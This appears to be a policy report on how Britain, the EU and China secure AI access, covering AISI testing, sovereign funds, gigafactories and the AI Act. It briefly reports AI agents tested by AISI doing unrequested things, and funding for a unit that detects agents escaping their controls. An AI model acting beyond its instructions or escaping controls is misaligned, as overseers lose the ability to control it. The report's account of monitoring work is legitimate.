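Beijing could also end the practice of giving models away. On 16 October, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Lutnick's June letter did almost the reverse, cutting off people who used a model over the internet. The draft exempts technology already public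 through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until it issues a final list, exporters of technologies on the draft list must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

These exemptions protect the models that people already have. Access to future models is less certain, because officials can refuse even a simplified licence. For now, Beijing has good reason to keep granting permission, because it gains influence from every foreign company that builds on Chinese models. A model as good at hacking as Mythos might change Beijing's mind, as Mythos changed Washington's.

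Running a free model still takes expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, so holding a single copy takes 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compression can roughly halve that number, but each copy can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a national health service would need many copies, probably on American chips.

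Downloadable models therefore work well as insurance against a cut-off. Offices and hospitals would keep running with AI of roughly last winter's standard. The models are weakest in cyber defence, where being six months behind can matter a lot, and having them now doesn't guarantee that next year's model will be released.

### What a middle power can copy

China is partly cut off because it can't freely buy the chips it wants, but it can retaliate. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that chip and car makers need, and in the truce that followed, the United States suspended a rule that would have widened its own export restrictions. China also writes the rules for its own market and is promoting a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its own models give it good protection, although Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the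 United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

Britain, Canada and even Germany can't copy most of what makes China's approach possible. China has 1.4 billion people, and in an Edelman survey cited by Fortune (2026), 87% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, against 32% of Americans. It trains enough engineers to staff dozens of labs. It generates more electricity than the United States and the EU combined, so it can run inefficient chips. It can clear villages for a data centre without years of planning inquiries. It has also spent decades and vast sums on chip factories that still can't match Taiwan's, and a middle power that copied only this spending would bear the expense without China's other advantages.

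US allies also can't openly smuggle chips or distil American models against the developers' terms without putting the alliance at risk.

China's methods for working with less compute are easier to copy, and the cheapest is to start from a model someone else has trained. The Huawei-led team adapted DeepSeek's largest model using a thousand Ascend chips, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Anthropic's rent for Colossus 1 works out to at most $50,000 a year per H100-equivalent. At that price, a government could rent the same computing power for about $3 million a month and adapt an open-weight model to its own language, laws and hospitals.

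## The United Kingdom: buying influence through testing, talent and small investments

Britain could adapt an open-weight model on Isambard-AI, an existing public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as powerful as an H100. It has seven times the computing power that the Huawei-led team used to adapt DeepSeek's model. Training a frontier model would be much harder. Even at its theoretical top speed, Isambard-AI would need about seven months to reach California's legal threshold for a frontier model, and the university researchers who share it would have to stop their own work.

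British ministers have put modest sums into public computing and start-ups, and set up an institute that tests other countries' models, rather than trying to build a frontier lab. They hope this will give Britain something that the labs and the US government want.

### Public computers and chips

The government wants to increase the computing power it lends to AI researchers twentyfold by 2030, a goal that the law firm Pinsent Masons discussed after the 2025 Spending Review. A twentyfold increase from Isambard-AI would be roughly 110,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat more than Huawei has at Horinger today. OpenAI had about fifteen times the UK target at the end of 2025.

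The government's target of a twentyfold increase in public compute over five years requires growth of about 80% a year. If global compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, Britain's public compute will fall to about a fifth of its present share of the world total, even if the government meets its target on time.

The government's record on delivery is poor. The Conservatives announced a very large supercomputer for Edinburgh in 2023, and Labour cancelled it in August 2024, then revived it. The 2025 Spending Review committed £750 million to the machine, according to Policy Connect, a British think tank, and the £1.1 billion *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) also includes it. It is due to arrive in 2030, according to Stan (2026) in *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*. Climate scientists and physicists will also want time on it, so only part of its capacity will go to AI.

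The hardware plan also backs British companies that develop chips and semiconductor technologies. This could give Britain more leverage than the supercomputer, because overseas chipmakers might come to rely on British designs. Some already rely on Arm, a Cambridge company whose processor designs are used in many AI data centres, although the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of it.

### What the Sovereign AI Fund buys

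In April 2026, the government launched a £500 million unit to back British AI companies, as SecurityBrief UK's *UK government launches GBP £500m Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) reported. It works like a venture capital fund, buying shares in young companies in the hope that a few become very valuable. The government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* names Callosum, which works on AI infrastructure, as the unit's first equity investment.

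A deal in November gives a better idea of how much control such investments bring. Agon, a London company founded by a former army officer and a defence entrepreneur, is building a simulated battlefield where developers can train and test military AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026), two government funds joined a $70 million investment round that valued Agon at $450 million. The round's investors together therefore bought about 13% to 16% of the company, depending on whether the valuation includes the new money. The government funds split that with several private investors, so they hold only a small minority stake.

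A small shareholder can't normally stop a company from selling itself to a foreign buyer, but the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review and block takeovers in sensitive fields, including AI and defence. The act does much less to stop a company from hiring its next 200 engineers in California. Agon already has an office in Berlin, and one of its founders describes its purpose as building defence AI "in Europe, for Europe". If Agon succeeds, Germany may benefit as much as Britain.

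The fund also helps start-ups find customers. In August it began a £100 million competition for British AI companies with products for public services, such as tools to shorten hospital waiting lists. A purchase can be worth more to a start-up than an investment of the same size, because the founders keep their shares and can show the next buyer that the product works in a hospital.

None of this could produce a frontier lab. The whole £500 million would pay for about five days of OpenAI's planned compute spending in 2026. More realistically, one of the fund's companies might, like the Varnian mirror-maker, supply a component that foreign labs can't easily get elsewhere. Most venture investments fail, so the fund will need to make many investments.

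### The October 2026 package

On 24 October, four days before the Budget, the chancellor, John Healey, announced most of an AI spending package. The figures below come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026), and Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), which covers the Budget-day additions.

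| Measure | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A new lab (£100 million), plus disease surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65 million) |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Testing models, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
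| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defence |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million extra | Stakes in British companies |
| Sovereign AI procurement scheme | £60 million | Buying research and development |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Detecting AI agents that escape their controls |
| Local AI partnerships | £30 million | Help for small firms and training for workers |
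| Cyber security in public services | £24 million | Hospitals, schools and councils |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18 million | Training chip designers |

The Cabinet Office later put the extra backing for the Sovereign AI Fund at £140 million rather than £60 million. The larger figure probably includes the procurement scheme, which would explain most of the difference.

About three-quarters of the money in the table pays for protection against hackers, diseases and runaway AI agents. Only about a fifth goes to British AI companies and chip design, although the Treasury says the package will reduce British dependence on other countries. The government is mostly preparing to live with AI that others build. That's a reasonable use of £700 million, because the money could protect many hospitals.

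### A national lab that runs on donated credits

The new AI Biosecurity Lab will use frontier AI to spot biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million between them. The companies' share is in kind, not cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will give £100 million in compute and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

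Model credits pay only for use of the donor's models at the donor's prices, so they probably cost the company less than their face value. The lab can't spend them on scientists' salaries, or on a competitor's model that turns out to be better at biology. Researchers who have built their tools around Claude or GPT will also have a reason to keep using it after the credits run out.

The arrangement is still a good deal for Britain. The government could have bought the same access as an ordinary customer, but it would have had to pay and might have waited longer for the most restricted models. OpenAI and Anthropic also benefit, because the lab will work with Britain's health security agency and its defence scientists, who have knowledge of dangerous diseases that no AI company has. Both companies can also present themselves as helping to prevent pandemics, for less than a day of Anthropic's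 revenue.

The British state is launching what it calls the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation, but two-thirds of the promised support is access that an American company can withdraw or the American government can forbid. If a similar order to June's came during an epidemic, British scientists could lose their main tools. They would be safer with a tested open-weight model on their own machines, and the London company Basecamp Research has also offered its biology models.

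In the same month, Nvidia promised $250 million of computing power to British AI safety research. Its nominal value is about £190 million, more than the Budget's extra money for the AI Security Institute. Researchers who depend on such gifts may find it harder to criticise the companies that give them.

### What early access AISI gets

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is Britain's most unusual asset in AI. Leading labs let its staff test new models before release. The government set up the institute in 2023, and it now employs more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, so the Budget's £120 million is a large increase.

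Labs give this access voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but note that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Its testers have also caught AI agents doing things nobody had asked them to do. In the spring, AISI tested Mythos, and ministers published a letter urging British businesses to take specific steps to improve their cyber security.

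The access stopped in September, when Anthropic released a new model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to AISI. This was a first for the company, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official who gave the reason as "Because they're American companies". Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models.

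On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, starting from Politico's report. But Mythos 5.1 was already out by 9 September, so the gap for Anthropic's models was at least a month, a long time in a year when labs were releasing major models every few weeks.

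Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, so Britain seems to have some influence in Washington. But its October request was small. Officials wanted Anthropic's best models only for a hundred or so government testers, whereas the exemption they failed to win in June would have opened those models to a whole country. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan, when asked whether the new arrangement would last, said a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

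### Does testing bring influence or only information?

AISI influences how people test AI. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Several of these bodies use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests, as do evaluators in the United States. A government testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon may well be using a method that British civil servants designed.

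AISI has much less influence over what labs do with the results. A lab that learns of a weakness before launch has good reason to fix it, since a public failure would embarrass the lab and might drive away customers. But AISI can't order a fix, delay the launch or take a dangerous model off the market. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but British users still lost access to the model three days after release.

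Labs can do without AISI, which limits its leverage. It gives them free, skilled testing by people with access to British intelligence on threats, and a government's involvement makes a launch look more responsible. But the American government has its own testing centre, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note growing competition from American nonprofits. Britain also can't withhold Inspect, because AISI has released the code publicly.

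For now, AISI gives Britain good information and some say over technical methods. The information is valuable in itself because it gives the government time to prepare. Most governments learn what a model can do to hospital computers from the launch announcement, but one that knows before the launch has a few months to prepare before criminals get something similar.

Parliament could give this access a legal basis. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British AI regulation, including the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of a power to stop a dangerous model. In October, the government had already proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever in the world they are, according to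 *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

But in early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. He warned that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). His position is compatible with the October clause because ministers could choose when to use a discretionary power, while a general duty would apply to every new model whatever the US government thought.

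Reynolds's worry is plausible, though he may overstate it. Suppose Parliament banned the sale of any frontier model that AISI hadn't tested, and the White House repeated its September request. An American lab couldn't satisfy both governments, and it would almost certainly obey its own. British users would then go without the new model until the dispute ended. The lab would lose British sales, which would give it a reason to lobby Washington on Britain's behalf. The outcome would depend on the value of those sales, which may be too small to justify a quarrel with the White House.

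### What Britain can do with Google DeepMind

The UK government's 2025 response to its AI Opportunities Action Plan lists Google DeepMind's London headquarters as one of the country's strengths. Britain benefits because DeepMind pays taxes and high salaries in London and trains researchers who may later found companies or join the civil service. DeepMind also has a research agreement with AISI, and its scientists will work with the new biosecurity lab.

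Google's ownership of DeepMind matters when British and American interests differ, because Google is subject to American law. If Lutnick had sent his June letter to Google instead of Anthropic, some DeepMind staff in London could have lost access to models they helped build, at least where those models counted as American technology.

The British government has legal power over companies in Britain. It could use its own export controls to restrict the transfer of technology developed in London, much as Lutnick did with Anthropic. Parliament could even nationalise DeepMind's British business. But the government would acquire offices, equipment and employment contracts, and it couldn't force researchers to stay. Many of DeepMind's staff work in California, and most of the chips they depend on are in Google's data centres abroad. Without those chips, DeepMind would soon cease to be a frontier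 lab. Other foreign investors would also be more reluctant to put research in Britain.

Ministers could more realistically ask Google for early access to its models for AISI, computing time for universities, or a promise to keep certain research teams in London. In return, they can offer visas, planning permission, public contracts and health data. The time to ask for stronger guarantees was 2014, when Google bought DeepMind. But the government had no equivalent of the 2021 takeover law then, and few ministers could have guessed how important a lab with a few dozen researchers would become.

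The current law could prevent another sale like DeepMind's. But investors put money into British start-ups partly because they hope to sell to a large American company. If ministers block such sales too often, founders will have trouble raising money or will set up in the United States from the start.

### £20 billion, a few niches or faster adoption

Part of the British technology industry thinks the government is spending far too little. It has called for £20 billion for AI and warns that Britain will otherwise become a "high-value AI customer", a country that spends heavily on the technology but has no part in making it.

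£20 billion would make a real difference, but it wouldn't put the UK at the frontier. At current exchange rates, it is about half of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. At the rate Anthropic pays for Colossus 1, it would rent about 520,000 H100-equivalents for a year. That would be plenty to run open-weight models across the health service and train respectable British ones.

Public finances are also tight. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) forecasts that the government will meet its main borrowing rule in 2029–30 with £15 billion to spare, and that debt interest will average £14 billion a year more than forecast in the spring. If the £20 billion were all public money and ministers spread it over five years, it would cost £4 billion a year. Britain could afford that, but the chancellor would have to raise taxes or cut something else.

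Others want Britain to become indispensable in a few niches. Cavanaugh and Camilleri favour AI assurance, the business of checking that AI systems are safe and do what their sellers claim. The industry already supports about 12,500 British jobs and adds over £1 billion a year to the economy. With the right policies, it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, according to a government roadmap. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to set requirements for assurance firms that check critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation service to certify the firms that meet them.

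That growth forecast looks optimistic, and a successful industry wouldn't necessarily bring leverage. Foreign labs could replace a British assurance firm with an American one fairly quickly. Methods for verifying an international agreement on AI, another suggested niche, might be harder to replace, because Washington and Beijing are unlikely to trust each other's inspectors. A niche in chip design would give Britain more leverage, since a manufacturer that has built a product around one design may need years to switch to another. But Britain can't know which of its niches will matter, or whether a foreign company will buy the firm that succeeds.

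Another camp cares more about using AI than owning it. As chancellor, Rachel Reeves set a goal for Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. The Treasury cites OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual productivity growth over the next decade. After ten years, workers would be about 4% to 14% more productive than they would otherwise have been. In an economy of roughly £3 trillion, even the low estimate would then be worth around £120 billion a year, far more than any plausible return on the Sovereign AI Fund.

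Those numbers make a strong economic case for adoption, but only if Britain keeps its access. Losing a three-day-old model in June did little damage, but a health service that had spent five years redesigning its clinics around one American model would suffer far more from a cut-off. The threat of one would also give Washington more power over Britain. Faster adoption therefore makes the first of the four questions more important.

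The government can reduce that risk without spending £20 billion. It could require public bodies to design systems that can switch models, and fund regular drills in which a hospital or tax office runs on an open-weight model for a day. Software would become somewhat more expensive, and Britain would fall behind in fields that require the best model. But it would get most of the gains from adoption without making every clinic dependent on a decision in Washington.

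### Britain on the four questions

Britain does poorly on access. The US government interrupted it twice in 2026, first for every British user and then for AISI. Britain's intelligence ties with the United States and DeepMind's presence in London did not prevent either interruption.

Britain's leverage is also modest. Testing skills, chip designs, health data and DeepMind's researchers make the country useful, but the government can't quickly withhold most of these assets, and it gives away some of the most useful ones.

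Britain has more of a voice than most middle powers. It will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and the prime minister has made AI a central theme. Narayan also wants AISI to help shape shared technical standards. This may give Britain a large part in deciding what labs are asked about safety, but the American government and the labs will have more say over what happens when the answers reveal problems.

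In AISI's tests, the leading open-weight models now trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The narrower gap gives Britain a better fallback if it loses access to American models, though attackers can download the same open-weight models. In two government pilots, frontier AI found more than 1,000 possible weak spots in public systems. British technicians can repair these without American models, though they may need those models to find more.

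## The European Union: gigafactories, Mistral and the power to regulate

The EU's economy is about five times the size of Britain's. It has a model developer, Mistral, and a law that binds any company selling general-purpose models there. It has also promised far more public money for AI than Britain has, but has firmly committed only a small part of it.

### From a €200 billion promise to a tender

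In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors had already pledged about €150 billion of that. The plan set aside €20 billion for gigafactories, which companies would build with public support.

Interest was strong at first. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 proposals covering 60 sites in 16 countries, according to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). The start of bidding then slipped from early 2026 to May, and again to 30 July. The Next Web's *The EU's €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* reports that by then only about ten groups were likely to bid. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, had lost enthusiasm for the slow, complicated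 process and was building its own data centre near Berlin without EU money. The Japanese investor SoftBank had announced up to €75 billion of data centres in France alone.

Bids for the AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. Bidders for large contracts usually file in the last few days, so the lack of early bids did not necessarily mean a lack of interest.

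The next delay was more worrying. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, is handling the tender. On 5 November it moved the deadline for the smaller sites to February 2027 because some governments hadn't yet secured the money in their national budgets. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) adds that anyone who had already filed a bid, for either size of site, had to resubmit it through a new link.

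### Who pays, who uses the machines and who makes the chips

The EU wants up to seven gigafactories in two sizes. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set these terms for each site:

| | Medium site (up to four) | Large site (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute at opening | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum after expansion | 75,000 H100-equivalents, 120 megawatts | 100,000 H100-equivalents, 150 megawatts |
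| Firm EU money | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible EU money for expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The EU's firm contribution is €1 billion. Its other €4 billion depends on the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments are still negotiating. Member states must at least match whatever the EU pays, so about €2 billion of the advertised €10 billion is firm.

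None of the committed public money pays for construction. The authorities promise to buy computing time for five years once a site is running, and the companies have to raise the money to build it. A site will cost at least €4–5 billion by the tender's estimate, and the EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of the site's computing equipment. If all seven sites open, the committed public money will average about €400 million a year, which is what the four biggest American spenders invest in a little over five hours.

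In return, researchers, public bodies and small companies get a guaranteed share of the computing time. The operators can sell the rest to screened customers anywhere in the world. Hyperscalers may rent large blocks and run their own services on them, exempt from most of the tender's sovereignty conditions. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the customers big enough to fill such a site probably include the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce.

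Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026) finds that the British company Nscale owns the AI chips at Sines, on the Portuguese coast, and Microsoft uses them. Portugal has also chosen Sines for its gigafactory bid and has offered up to €200 million of public money, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

The tender requires European control of almost everything except the chips, which need not be European. A European-controlled company must lead each consortium, staff in the EU must run the machines, and operating data must stay under EU law. Bidders also need a plan to run the site on European software within four years of opening.

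The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American chip companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to secure supplies, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. As part of its 2025 trade deal with the United States, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, which is more than the gigafactories' hoped-for budget of €30 billion. So even if European law protected the data in a gigafactory from American courts, the site would still need the US government's permission to replace its chips.

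Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports that the Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028. Winners have up to 18 months to open their sites after signing a contract. The smaller sites will probably miss the mid-2028 target, since their bids aren't due until February 2027.

### The largest sites in megawatts

The electrical power that a site's computing equipment can draw is a simple measure of its size.

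| Site | Main user | Power now (megawatts) | Planned power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,246 | 1,531 in 2027 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 | 1,925 in 2028 |
| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 | – |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | Mistral | 44 | – |
| Sines, Portugal | Microsoft | 33 | 233 in 2027 |
| A large EU gigafactory | Various | 0 | At least 150 after expansion |

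Epoch AI estimated the current American figures, and NVIDIA published the figure for Mistral's site. In November, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 from 946 megawatts to 1,246. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI's database covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute, so the EU may well have a bigger site than Mistral's. But Colossus 2 has 28 times as much power as Mistral's site, and a European site anywhere near that size would be hard to miss.

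Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's decline, estimates that Europe, including Britain and Norway, will have around 2,000 megawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2026. The two largest American sites together already have more. Among the bigger projects on the way in Europe, Euronews (2026) lists a 240-megawatt site near Lille and one of 350 to 750 megawatts at Strängnäs in Sweden.

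At their minimum expanded size, all seven gigafactories together would have 600,000 H100-equivalents, about 40% of what Colossus 2 has today. They could be much larger, because the tender requires more power than that many chips would need. Epoch AI's projection for Sines in 2027 implies about 2,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that density, the seven sites' 930 megawatts could power about 1.9 million. Installing that many would depend on finding customers.

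According to Quartz (2026), the Commission expects the gigafactories and 19 smaller "AI factories" attached to public supercomputers to more than double the EU's AI computing capacity. By comparison, the world's capacity has recently more than doubled every year.

### Mistral as a European frontier lab

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, mostly from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The round was very large for a European start-up, but it would cover only two weeks of OpenAI's compute spending in 2026. Mistral has since borrowed $830 million for its data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris.

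Nvidia says the site holds 18,000 of its chips, while the news outlet Aigazine says 13,800. Either way, the site has roughly 35,000 to 45,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about forty times as much computing power at the end of 2025.

Mistral is expanding quickly. W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) describes a 10-megawatt site for running finished models. Kritik Bakis' *The Data Centers Have Arrived at the Edge of the Arctic Circle* (2026) covers construction in Borlänge, Sweden, where Mistral plans to lease $1.4 billion of infrastructure. Mistral aims to have 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by 2027, about a tenth of what OpenAI had two years earlier.

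Mistral's models reflect its shortage of computing power. It trained Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Even running nonstop at their theoretical top speed, those chips would need more than a year to do the amount of computation that California uses to define a frontier model. At release, Mistral Large 3 had no version that reasons at length before answering, while the leading American and Chinese labs already had such models. The best open-weight models are still Chinese, so a German hospital that chooses Mistral gives up some quality for a supplier under European law.

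Many customers are happy to make that trade. Mistral adapts models for companies that want to run them on their own machines, and it is moving into engineering for aircraft, cars and semiconductors. The Financial Times put its annualised revenue at more than $400 million in February 2026, which is substantial, but Anthropic had started the year with more than twenty times as much. Mistral's sales can pay for more data centres, but not as quickly as the labs it would have to catch can add them.

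Mistral also relies on American companies. In February 2024, Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral and began selling its models through Microsoft's cloud. This embarrassed the French government, which had argued for lighter AI rules months before, partly to protect Mistral as a European champion. The investment is too small to give Microsoft control, and Mistral can now serve customers from its own data centre.

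Nvidia would be much harder to replace. It owns shares in Mistral and supplies the chips in Mistral's main data centre. If Washington blocked exports of AI chips to France, Mistral could keep running its existing models but would struggle to train better ones.

### What the AI Act requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them, explain the models to companies that build on them, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how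 to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to fix a model or take it off the EU market, and the Commission can fine developers who don't comply. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such powers, but it sees many models before release. The AI Act applies only when a developer puts a model on the EU market. It gave the EU's cybersecurity agency no right to use Mythos before Anthropic invited it.

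The Commission has softened its position on other AI rules. In 2025 it dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. That July, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Mistral and ASML, asked it to pause the AI Act for two years. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by up to 16 months. It left the duties of frontier developers largely intact.

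An older dispute, under EU privacy law, shows what European rules can achieve. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later with an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training, so one national regulator had changed the product for users across Europe. But the changes were cheap to make, and OpenAI risked losing a large market if it refused.

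In July 2024, Meta announced that it would withhold its new models that understood images as well as text from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. When it released the weights of such models that autumn, the licence excluded companies based in the EU. European rules can therefore change a product only as long as selling it in Europe is worth the effort of complying.

Enforcing the EU's rules could also bring retaliation from Washington. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. The EU is vulnerable to such limits because it plans to fill its gigafactories with American chips.

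### Why a rich bloc spends so little

All 27 governments must agree to the EU's long-term budget, and the European Parliament must consent. Any one government can therefore hold up the €4 billion meant for expanding the gigafactories, perhaps over an unrelated dispute about farm subsidies.

The EU could borrow the money instead, as it did in 2020, when governments agreed to raise up to €750 billion for recovery from the pandemic. But the EU's treaties require its budget to balance, and lawyers disagree about how far the treaties allow borrowing for ordinary spending. The 2020 plan relied partly on a treaty article about exceptional circumstances. Germany's constitutional court accepted the plan in 2022, partly because the borrowing was limited and tied to the pandemic. When governments used the same article in 2025 for €150 billion of defence loans, the European Parliament sued over being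 bypassed. Slowly falling behind in AI would be even harder to present as an emergency.

The political obstacle is at least as large. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, called for more joint borrowing in a 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness, and Germany's finance minister rejected the idea the same day.

Governments also compete to host the sites. According to EuroHPC JU, a country that pledges money to the gigafactories doesn't have to pay if no site on its territory wins. This protects taxpayers, but it gives Spain, for example, little reason to help fund a bigger site in France. Eighteen of the 27 member states have signed up, but not the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the programme's national approach "completely stupid" and wants something much larger that covers all of Europe.

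Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reports that Nokia, Nscale and three other companies want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. This lets small countries share the cost but spreads the chips across four countries. The tender limits how thinly the chips can be spread by requiring at least one site in each project to reach 75,000 H100-equivalents.

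European companies also pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, according to Draghi's report. If European power costs €60 more per megawatt-hour, a 150-megawatt gigafactory running at full capacity would pay about €80 million a year more than an American rival. Judging by Epoch AI's cost estimate for Sines, building and equipping the gigafactory would cost around €5 billion, or €1 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. Expensive electricity is therefore a fairly small handicap compared with the price of chips. Waiting for power may matter more. The Japanese bank MUFG (2026) describes queues for grid connections and scarce land in Europe's main data-centre cities.

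### One large effort, or better use of other people's models?

Silicon Continent's *Should everyone get an AI industry?* argues that Europe's share of the world's AI compute, about 5%, would be enough to work close to the frontier if it were concentrated in a few places. The arithmetic supports this, since 5% of the world total at the end of 2025 was roughly a million H100-equivalents, about what Anthropic had.

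But much of that hardware already has an owner and a customer, as at Sines. A European lab would need to rent it at market prices or wait for new machines. The German think tank interface also objects that Europe has too few frontier labs to keep very large clusters busy. American data centres grew because labs such as OpenAI were waiting to use them.

Europe could get around this by paying for a lab and a data centre together, but governments would then have to choose the lab. Mistral is the obvious candidate, so German and Polish taxpayers would support a French company with no guarantee that it would catch up. The EU's governments have struggled to commit €2 billion over five years, and a serious attempt would probably need tens of billions of euros a year.

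The alternative is to use the best models available and spend the money elsewhere. European factories could gain a lot from AI that others trained, much as they gained from American computers. The Commission's Apply AI programme already supports this with funding calls worth up to €1 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. That is as much as the EU's own firm contribution to the gigafactories. The objection, as with faster adoption in Britain, is that Washington could repeat the June ban.

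The gigafactories would help more with that problem than with catching OpenAI. Even at their minimum opening size, the seven sites would have 220,000 H100-equivalents. One copy of Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model, needs about 35 H100s, so the sites could run roughly 6,000 copies, enough to keep many hospitals and ministries running through a cut-off. But the governments would first need a right to use that capacity. Under the tender, they are buying only a share of it, and a consortium only has to make a "best-efforts" attempt to clear space for their largest jobs. If Microsoft had rented most of a site, European hospitals might have to wait. EuroHPC JU could ask for emergency access in the contracts, although that would make the sites less attractive to Microsoft and to the investors who want its business.

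### The EU on the four questions

The US can cut off the EU's access to frontier AI almost as easily as Britain's, and the EU's gigafactories will need American chips. The EU's one clear advantage over Britain on access is Mistral, whose models would stay available if the US did this.

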